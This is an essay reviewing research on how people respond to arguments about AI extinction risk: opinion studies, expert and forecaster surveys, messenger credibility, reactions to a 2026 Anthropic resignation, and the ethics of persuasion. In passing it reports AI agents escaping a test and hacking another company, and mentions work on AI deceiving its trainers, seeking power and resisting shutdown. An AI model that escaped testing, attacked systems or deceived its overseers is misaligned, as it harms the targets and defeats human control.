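Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present attitude, and then for the attitude they would have had without the information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* gives an example from a survey about a new variant of COVID-19. When asked directly about change, 39% said they had become more concerned. With the recommended questions, the figure was 17%. The share who had become less concerned also fell, from 16% to 8%.

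Wilson's pilot report also wrongly treats its effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) as evidence that the readings moved people's concern by a moderate amount. In this kind of analysis, *f* measures how far the four readings differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount. The differences between the readings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179), though the story about gradual loss of control scored highest, which may be worth testing on more people.

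### What machine-learning researchers liked reading

Material that persuades campaigners impresses technical audiences less. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 researchers to score eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 for how much they liked each one, agreed with it and found it informative. The researchers were chosen at random from those with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences.

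The researchers most liked posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on how AI systems change in kind as they grow. A talk by Gates on what researchers think of AI risk and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next. They least liked an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why AI systems might learn to deceive their trainers and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI, though Gates and Burns had thought both were excellent. In their comments, the researchers asked to hear from people in their own field and to see evidence instead of philosophy, speculation and fear.

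The readings differed in content as well as in how technical their language was, so the ratings don't establish that a speaker should make the extinction argument in more technical language. As a reader on LessWrong pointed out, Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, whereas Carlsmith's talk is almost entirely about these subjects. Another reader suggested that an article that didn't discuss AI risk at all could have won. AI Impacts came close to showing this when its dummy argument about music ranked third of eleven for being compelling. The ratings may mean that researchers like introductions to AI risk that say little about the risk itself.

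The researchers also knew who had written each piece, so they may have called a piece "speculative" partly because of its author's standing. They all got the readings in the same order, starting with Bowman and an essay by Stuart Russell, then Steinhardt, then Carlsmith and Cotra. A commenter expected a person's first encounter with the arguments to depend heavily on which piece they read first. Nobody read Carlsmith first, so the ratings can't show whether his piece would have done better or worse in that position.

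Some of the gaps are small. Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's 5.4, and another commenter calculated that this difference could easily be due to chance. Gates and Burns described their survey as a small pilot. It didn't measure beliefs before and after reading, so we can't tell from it whether even the favourite changed anyone's mind.

### Experts who had not met the argument

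For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again.

Field assigned four passages at random. Three were Russell's essay on the danger of misaligned AI, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, from WIRED, was about AI but mentioned neither extinction nor human-level systems. It served as a baseline, which the Harvard survey and the Observatory's studies lack.

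People became very slightly more concerned, and the passages' effects did not differ detectably. Field thinks this supports the idea that experts have worldviews that resist change, with one group seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that may escape control. Some participants were irritated, and one complained that the writer of his passage extrapolated "naively" from a graph.

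The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. By the sample-size formula used earlier, groups of 22 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations, which for these statements is one point on a five-point scale. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might lower that to 0.6 or 0.7 points. The extinction headlines in Zurich moved readers by 0.28, and an effect of that size on Field's experts would probably have gone undetected.

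His results on familiarity are more informative. Of those asked, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. (In his abstract, he gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, but that figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well.) These people know how to build AI systems but are close to newcomers to the extinction argument.

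Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so worry could also cause familiarity. The correlation is also weak, and the safety researchers alone could account for much of it, since they know the vocabulary and mostly reject the claim that the risks are overstated. Most of these researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded Field's work.

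Before reading anything, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### Eight weeks of argument

Field's participants read for less than five minutes, whereas those in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had two months. For that study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it, in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other specialists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy,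 the foundation that paid for the project.

The sceptics and concerned participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, with each person summarising the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

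Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had responded to GPT-4 better than they had expected. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

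In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, but they differed over how quickly AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. For the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

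The concerned gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments and asked for demonstrations. One of the best questions the groups found for narrowing their disagreement was whether, by 2030, evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They expected even that answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Sceptics today would also have the OpenAI agents' escape and the attack on Hugging Face to consider, so the 2023 forecasts are a poor guide to what they would say now.

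Little change in belief over two months is fairly normal for this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent described a change in belief, 24% described none, and the rest said the question was too complicated for either answer. Like Wilson's pilot, these figures rely on people's memories of how their own beliefs changed.

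### Why newcomers might move more

Measuring changes of opinion in percentage points exaggerates the contrast between newcomers and sceptics. Someone who doubles an estimate of 0.1% moves only 0.1 percentage points, while someone who starts at 50% can move much further. Comparing changes in odds is fairer.

| Group | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory, 500 people, one article or video (mean) | 13.5% | 20.3% | 1.6 |
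| Harvard, people who knew a little (mean, assuming they started at 50%) | 50% | 62% | 1.6 |
| Harvard, everyone (mean) | 50.5% | 56.9% | 1.3 |
| Sceptical forecasters (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts, one short argument (mean) | 24% | 25.3% | 1.07 |
| Concerned forecasters (median) | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

Odds calculated from group averages are only a rough guide to how individuals responded. But if the sceptics' odds had risen by the same factor as the Harvard newcomers', their estimate would have gone from 0.10% to about 0.16%. The sceptics moved less than that, after far more discussion, but the difference between the groups is much smaller than a comparison of 12 percentage points with 0.02 suggests.

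One explanation for the rest is that newcomers know less, so they learn more from the same hour. The Harvard attendees who knew a great deal may have kept their views because they heard little that was new, rather than out of stubbornness.

If the researchers had already had a 12-point rise when they first heard the argument, they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. They arrived at about the same level, and the newcomers left with higher estimates than they did. Perhaps the effect of a first hearing fades, or people who keep reading come across good objections. The newcomers' answers may also have risen partly out of politeness, or people who attend such a talk without knowing the argument may already be worried about AI for some other reason. A third poll in the summer would have distinguished fading from most of the other explanations.

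Newcomers may also hold weaker views, although a person can know little about AI risk and be sure it is nonsense, or know a lot and be undecided. Kestin and Soares asked about confidence before the talk, so their data could show whether unsure people changed their views more than equally knowledgeable people who were confident, but they don't report that comparison.

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The Harvard audience chose to come and listen. The Forecasting Research Institute took its sceptics from an earlier tournament in which participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. It wanted people who had still put extinction by AI below 1%, so in effect it selected people who had already heard the argument and not been persuaded. People picked for very low forecasts should also drift upwards a little even if nobody talks to them, because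 of regression toward the mean. This isn't a concern with the Harvard audience.

None of these studies can separate all three explanations. The Harvard survey comes closest to isolating the effect of knowledge, because everyone heard the same talk and came by the same route, but it doesn't separate knowledge from firmness of opinion, and it measured knowledge too late. With enough participants, Field's random assignment could separate a message's effect from demand and drift. His experts also offer an unusual test, because many had firm technical opinions but knew little about the argument. They should move as much as the Harvard newcomers if only ignorance of the argument matters, and less if firm views matter. His sample was too small to show which happened.

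To settle it, researchers could recruit members of the public and machine-learning researchers through the same kind of paid invitation, and ask about familiarity and confidence several days in advance. They would then randomly assign people in each group to hear either the case for AI risk or a talk on something else. The answer options would need to distinguish between probabilities below 5%. The lowest option at Harvard was "under 5%", and all 11 of the forecasting sceptics would have chosen it before and after, whatever they had learned in between.

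## Who gives the warning

Nate Soares's talk at Harvard might have affected listeners differently if a priest or a professor with no campaign to promote had given it. Most listeners can't check claims about future AI systems, so they have to decide how much to trust the speaker. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes the same problem in science generally, where people asked to act on a finding seldom see the data or code behind it.

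Listeners can consider what a messenger knows, what the messenger stands to gain, and whether the messenger is one of their own. Knowledge is a reason to think a warning is accurate, and motive affects whether it seems sincere. A messenger from the listeners' own party, church or profession seems more likely to want what they want. Few messengers have all three advantages. The head of an AI company knows a lot about AI but profits from it, while a pastor may have a congregation's trust but know little about AI.

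### What Americans think of AI scientists

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked a national panel of US adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general from 1 to 5, where a higher score is always more favourable.

| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
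|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans rate AI scientists lower than scientists in general by 0.26 points on competence, 0.59 on trustworthiness and 0.52 on shared values. They mostly accept that AI scientists know their subject but are less sure about their motives and values. Scientists in other fields have a milder version of this problem. According to *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals*, people see scientists as expert but cold, and audiences usually judge a speaker's warmth before competence.

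A poor score does not necessarily make a warning less believable. The lowest rating in the table reflects a belief that AI research has harmful side effects, and anyone who holds that belief already accepts part of the warning. The survey also didn't define "AI scientists", so people who pictured company employees may think better of a university researcher.

### Experiments that change only the source

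In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on nuclear-powered submarines, was attributed either to the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across the articles, a net of about 23% of students moved towards the writer's conclusion when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the arguments better than who had made them.

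In 2004, Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research on source credibility and concluded that credible sources are usually more persuasive. The effect is weaker, for example, when people learn who the source is only after reading the message. A newcomer who reads an unsigned explanation of AI risk and then discovers that an AI company wrote it may therefore react differently from one who saw the company's name at the top.

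In a larger experiment, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries impressive-sounding nonsense about the cosmos, attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. Participants generally found it more credible from the scientist, though the difference was smaller among religious people. This suggests that a scientific title makes a claim more believable even when the claim is meaningless. But the scientist was a particle physicist and the text was about the cosmos, so a spiritual leader might do better with a warning about what people owe one another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) repeats the experiment on language models.

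The closest experiment on AI concerns its effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of four short texts or a control group. Two texts said that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two said that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries. One text in each pair cited a scientific source and the other a news article. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100.

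The negative text lowered ratings by 28.4 points when it cited a scientist and 30.4 when it cited the news. The positive text raised them by 20.4 and 20.7. The source made a detectable difference to only one of many outcomes, people's preference for a fridge with AI (p = 0.036), and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance. The researchers cite a 2019 study by Hafner and colleagues with a similar result. It tested four kinds of messenger for advice on home heating and found an effect from the content of the message but not from the messenger.

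Messengers may still matter in debates about AI despite these results, because the two sources in the experiment differed little. The news article was a plausible place to read about research, so readers had little reason to think its author knew less than a scientist. Neither source had an obvious stake in the claim or belonged to a political camp, so the experiment didn't test the effects of motive or group membership. It could also have missed moderate effects, since the fridge result implies a margin of error of about eight points for comparisons between the two sources on that question.

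### No test of the extinction warning

No published experiment appears to have attributed the same extinction warning to different kinds of people, such as a company head, a departing employee, an academic, a religious leader or a politician. The closest evidence comes from Engagious, whose first script relied on warnings from three executives and failed to convince conservatives. Everyone in that round heard about the same three executives, so the result doesn't show whether a general or a pastor would have done better. The AI Impacts sentence about expert opinion also did badly, but it named no expert, and nobody saw it attributed to a different source.

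The experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could write one 200-word warning and randomly vary the line that introduces the author, with one version naming no author. Job titles would be better than famous names, because people's opinions of someone like Elon Musk depend on much more than AI. Participants would say how likely they think a catastrophe is, then how much they think the author knows, what the author stands to gain, and whether the author is "someone like me". To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions, researchers would need about 390 people per version, or 2,340 for five job titles and the version with no author.

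Two more versions could directly test the effect of perceived motive. In both, the author would be an engineer who had resigned from an AI company. Readers of one version would learn that the engineer had given up valuable shares by leaving, and readers of the other that the engineer had kept them. Both engineers would have the same knowledge, so any difference in how much readers believed them should come from what readers inferred about their motives.

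### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years working there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, found this reply more shocking than the resignation because former employees had made claims like Coxon's before.

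*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the response to Coxon's post with responses to earlier warnings. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, warned in a post that "the world is in peril", and it had about a million views in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, now a Nobel laureate, had put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

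Coxon was much less eminent than Hinton or Leike, so greater authority can't explain why his warning spread further than theirs. Lichtenberg mainly credits timing. In early 2026, a majority had come to oppose data centres, and the public was ready to hear bad news about the industry. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, which leads more people to repeat it. Cascades can spread true or false warnings, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right.

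Hubinger's reply may also have mattered. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) credits it with making the warning "vastly more explosive". A company can dismiss a warning from one unhappy employee more easily than one from a senior researcher who still works there. Politicians from opposing parties also reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Because all of this happened in one week, nobody can tell how far the warning would have spread if any one of these events had not happened. View counts also measure only how often the post appeared on a screen, and some of those viewers must have thought Coxon was wrong.

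### Why later polls can't show what the warnings did

A week later, 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, which led Landymore to report that most Americans were "buying" what AI leaders told them. The poll doesn't support that conclusion because it measured opinion only once, after the warnings. The same people might have given similar answers in August.

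Answers to poll questions asked both before and after the warnings changed little. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters) | 36% in August | 39% in September |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% in March | 53% in September |

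The Reuters figure was a record, but Reuters only began asking the question in March. Each poll has a margin of error of three points, so the margin for the change between them is about four, and a three-point rise could be chance. Neither question was about extinction, so many more people could have come to expect it without affecting either result. Before the warnings, 27% of voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction by AI was likely. That figure can't be compared with Politico's 63%, because a "moderate" risk can be well short of likely.

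Even a clear rise would have had several possible causes. The full extent of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face had become public in August, and opposition to data centres had been growing for months. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less favourable that year after improving for two years. Worry may also have drawn some of the attention to the warnings, since people who already feared AI had more reason to read and share Coxon's post.

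Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not solve the problem. In the Reuters poll, 69% had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Suppose that 45% of these people had a negative view of AI, compared with 26% of everyone else. The 19-point gap looks like the effect of the news. But if the figures in August were 42% and 23%, the gap already existed, and both groups became more negative by the same three points. (These figures are invented, but they produce the poll's real totals of 36% and 39%.)

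A survey already under way on 8 September would be better evidence, because researchers could compare people who answered in the days just before the post with similar people who answered just after it, when little else had changed. They could also interview the same people in August and September, or ask a randomly chosen half of a group to read the post. The first two methods would estimate the effect of the whole week's news, including the senators' reactions. Only an experiment that attributed the same words to different authors could show whether it mattered that the warning came from Coxon.

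### Warnings as advertising

AI companies may benefit from telling people that their product is dangerous. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the companies have spent enormous sums and need investors and customers to believe that AI is extraordinarily powerful. In Serazio's view, few claims suggest more power than the ability to end civilisation, and a system capable of that could surely handle routine office work. Serazio adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

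In his view a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and it can help to sell AI "intentional or not". He is describing what warnings do for the industry and leaves open whether they are true, so a listener who concludes from this that they are false is going beyond his argument. A speaker's motive can be a good reason to discount their word, but it can't refute an argument whose premises anyone can examine.

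The commercial effect is also uncertain. The Blaze's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason* argues that when builders speculate about catastrophe, the public naturally becomes uneasy. The polls are at least as consistent with this as with the idea that the warnings work as advertising. In the Reuters survey, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. But Serazio's argument depends most on investors and corporate customers, who may react differently from the public. Researchers could test this by showing managers a description of an AI product with or without an extinction warning from its maker, then asking how capable they think it is and what they would pay for it.

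### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Coxon anticipated the objection and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His denial proves little, since someone running a marketing stunt would also deny it. The shares he gave up are better evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they own any of their shares and that he left after four. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

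People seem to give more weight to warnings that go against the speaker's own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor. An AI developer who calls for strict limits on AI is in a similar position, unless the audience thinks the limits would mainly hurt competitors.

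Giving more weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's interest can also be sound reasoning. Suppose a listener starts with a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) that the danger is serious. A chief executive who benefits from dramatic talk would warn of it with a probability of 80% if it were serious and 60% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so the listener should end at about 6.6%. An employee who would lose money by speaking out is less likely to give a warning, say with a probability of 20% if the danger were serious and 4% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 5, so the listener should end at about 21%.

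This calculation assumes that the listener picked the employee in advance, but the public hears about whoever resigns. If 200 employees each had a 4% chance of warning the public when there was no serious danger, the chance of at least one warning would be 1 − 0.96²⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. One resignation would then be almost no evidence of serious danger. The number of people who speak out would be more informative, because the listener should expect about 8 of the 200 to do so without a serious danger and about 40 with one.

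By that standard, the responses from Coxon's colleagues add some support to his warning. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed his account, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. But signing a letter with a thousand others is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and people can want a slower pace without expecting extinction. The employees also talk to each other, and some joined Anthropic because they already feared AI, so their opinions aren't independent.

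Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong. It also doesn't rule out every selfish motive. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so if Serazio is right that warnings raise the value of AI companies, Coxon could profit from his own. If warnings damage the industry instead, his post could add to his losses by lowering the value of those shares. He also became famous, which he may or may not have wanted.

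Hubinger's reply shows why it helps to judge a message claim by claim. His estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone is compatible with reading his warning as a sales pitch, because it implies that the technology is very powerful. His admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence is harder to explain that way, because it makes the company look unprepared to customers and regulators. He softened the admission by adding that he believes Anthropic is trying its best.

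Listeners have most reason to suspect advertising when a warning is vague, comes near a share sale and includes no proposal that would cost the speaker's company money. They have less reason when the speaker loses by giving the warning, admits a specific failure or asks for rules that would bind his own employer. A company head's call for everyone to slow down together falls in between, because it would set his company back but also hold back its rivals. The speaker's motive matters much less when outsiders can check the claim. OpenAI itself has said that its agents escaped a test and hacked another company, and a listener can accept that without trusting anyone's forecast of catastrophe.

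### Trust in the companies

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In September 2026, 3% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had a lot of trust in them, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. Many Americans also suspect the companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 71% thought they were doing it to advance science and medicine. At least 49% must have said both, so many of those who thought the companies wanted power also thought they wanted to advance science and medicine.

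Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found that people most trusted university AI researchers for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. This rose to 31% among people who said they had no knowledge of AI, who are the most likely to be new to the extinction argument. Even among people very concerned about AI's long-term impact, 30% trusted nobody.

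Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) also puts independent scientists first. It reports that 54% trust them to make decisions about AI, while 13% trust the heads of AI companies. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 54% includes people who trust scientists "some", while the 13% includes only those who trust company heads "a lot". The 18% of Americans who use AI several times a day are an exception. On regulation, they trust the judgement of an AI company's head over their member of Congress's by 44% to 34%, while the public as a whole prefers Congress by 34% to 26%.

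All these questions are about whether people trust companies to guide or decide things, which is different from believing a company's warning. Someone who distrusts a tobacco executive has no reason to doubt him when he admits that cigarettes kill. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders were sincere about the danger, about twice the share of Quinnipiac respondents who had at least some trust in them. The polls used different samples and questions, but they suggest that many people believe the warnings of leaders they don't trust.

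### Party and belonging

In early 2025, Americans' opinions of AI scientists had little to do with their politics. Walter and colleagues found that ideology explained 2% of the variation in those opinions, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists in 2023. On a five-point scale, the average gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points for AI scientists and 1.32 for climate scientists. At that time, a scientist warning about AI could expect liberals and conservatives to respond fairly similarly.

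Opinions of AI itself have since become more partisan. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 these figures had reversed, to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so some people may have been expressing confidence in the government that oversees AI. Still, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

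The partisan gap in fear of extinction predates the September warnings. YouGov's March 2026 survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. YouGov's September figures cover only AI and divide people by ideology instead of party, so they can't show whether the gap grew that month.

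A messenger from the audience's own side may matter more as the issue becomes partisan. Cruz could reassure conservatives that fear of AI isn't a left-wing cause, and Sanders could reassure people on the left who see it as a distraction by rich technologists. Nobody has tested either effect. Politicians also start at a disadvantage, since most voters trust neither party to handle AI, according to an NBC News poll described in The Washington Times (2026).

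There is even less evidence on other kinds of shared identity. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, women were more favourable than men to a pause in AI development, although most prominent people warning about AI are men. This is some evidence that audiences don't respond mainly to people like themselves, but women might have been even more favourable if they had heard the warnings from other women.

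## What this means for honest persuasion

A speaker who has read the research could use it to plan a talk. She might mention children before she brings up extinction, or replace an executive's warning with the story of an AI agent that escaped. Choices like these can be dishonest, even though every talk has some order and emphasis and she can't avoid influencing people through them.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates the point with a crowded subway train. A man on his way to a job interview will inevitably bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival candidate out just as the doors close. A surgeon faces a subtler version of the problem, because patients seem more willing to have an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate, and even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first.

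### Three tests for manipulation

A useful test for manipulation is whether an influence makes people reason worse. By this test, an appeal to fear isn't manipulative if the fear is proportionate to the danger. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuaders, who give people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who deceive them. The test is a more useful version of many philosophers' view that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, that view covers subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but hardly any ordinary talk. If it covers every influence except argument, it condemns graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.

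Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Other philosophers say that hiding the aim is enough. This test misses manipulation that is completely open, such as when a teenager nags for a phone and the parents know exactly what the teenager is trying to achieve.

Another test is whether the audience would object on learning why the speaker built the message that way. Robert Goodin's account supports this test, since he counts influence as manipulative when it is deceptive and goes against people's "putative will". To apply it, a speaker can imagine reading her planning notes to the audience. But some people will object to any plan to argue for a conclusion they dislike. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely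 fear extinction, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever messages turn people against AI. Ng also opposes slowing AI down, so he might dislike these campaigns however they chose their messages. A fairer test is whether people who came to agree with the speaker would still object.

A message that fails a test for manipulation isn't necessarily wrong. Few philosophers would condemn an interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone could claim the same excuse. But unlike the interrogator, who knows there is a bomb, she may be mistaken about AI, and the people she has manipulated are badly placed to correct her. On one common view, manipulation counts against an act even when the stakes outweigh it, so she should choose an honest message if it works about as well.

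### The case for each way of starting

A speaker who starts with present harms can talk about things people already care about, such as their children and their jobs, and offer evidence they can check. Extinction also came last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, a campaigner whose main concern is extinction, recommends taking "side roads" to get there. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, describes worries about jobs, surveillance and children as symptoms of one disease, the unaccountable power of a few investors and executives. If he is right, a speaker who starts with those worries is already talking about her main subject.

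The best reason to start with extinction is that it tells people what the speaker actually thinks. MIRI's view is that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page he wrote with Yudkowsky, Soares says this is because arguments a speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly wrong. He adds that there may be no time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. Starting with extinction also means anyone who leaves after five minutes has heard the main point.

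Soares recalls a dinner at which people worried about AI would mention only the risk of terrorists using it. An elected official replied that he was much more afraid of superintelligence wiping out humanity. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour reports that his group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction and that 112 backed its campaign. A sceptical reader counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112. He looked up five of the 35 and found that one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. These cases show that some politicians will listen to the extinction argument, but they don't show that a talk starting with AI's effect on jobs would have done worse.

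A speaker can also present both subjects together with the main counterarguments. This gives listeners the most help in reaching their own conclusion and prepares them for objections they will meet later. It takes longer and may persuade fewer people, since estimates of the risk fell in the small AI Impacts poll that included unanswered counterarguments. If the objections are good, though, an honest speaker has to accept a lower estimate as the right result.

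### The charge of bait and switch

In a bait and switch, a shop advertises a cheap television, then tells customers it has sold out and steers them towards an expensive one. Critics could accuse a campaigner of doing the same if she attracts parents by talking about child safety and then asks them to oppose superintelligence. She might do worse if she never mentioned superintelligence and counted their signatures as support for stopping it.

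The usual reply is that present and future harms are connected. Both can happen when companies that fear falling behind release systems they don't fully understand, and some remedies would help with both.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | Protect some children | Almost none |
| Retraining for workers | Helps some people who lose jobs | None |
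| Independent testing before release | Could catch chatbots that encourage self-harm | Could catch some dangerous abilities, but not an escape during testing |
| Liability for developers | Compensates victims and encourages care | Encourages care, though nobody could sue after an extinction |
| A halt to more capable systems | Prevents some new harms but leaves today's chatbots in use | Addresses the risk directly |

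The overlap is real, but Soares concedes that it is partial. A halt would help with most present harms, while several popular remedies for those harms would do nothing about extinction. Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted by Transformer, fears that a broad movement would therefore drop the issue of extinction altogether. In that case the campaigners would never switch to arguing about extinction, and they would be the ones who did not get what they wanted.

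Even a complete overlap wouldn't fully answer the charge of dishonesty. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders should appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. A campaigner can check whether she is following this rule by asking whether she would still support a child-safety law if she learned that it did nothing to prevent extinction. If she would, child safety is one of her own reasons, even if it isn't her main one.

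ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes led to a dispute of this kind. In the discussion below *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, one critic called the campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. He thought heavy regulation of deepfakes would not be worthwhile if there were no extinction risk. Alfour replied that deepfakes make fraud and non-consensual pornography much easier, and that most people consider stopping such pornography a moral priority. If Alfour believed this when the campaign ran, the campaign satisfied Dowding's rule. But the critic's suspicion shows how a campaign can lose trust once people know its organisers' larger aim.

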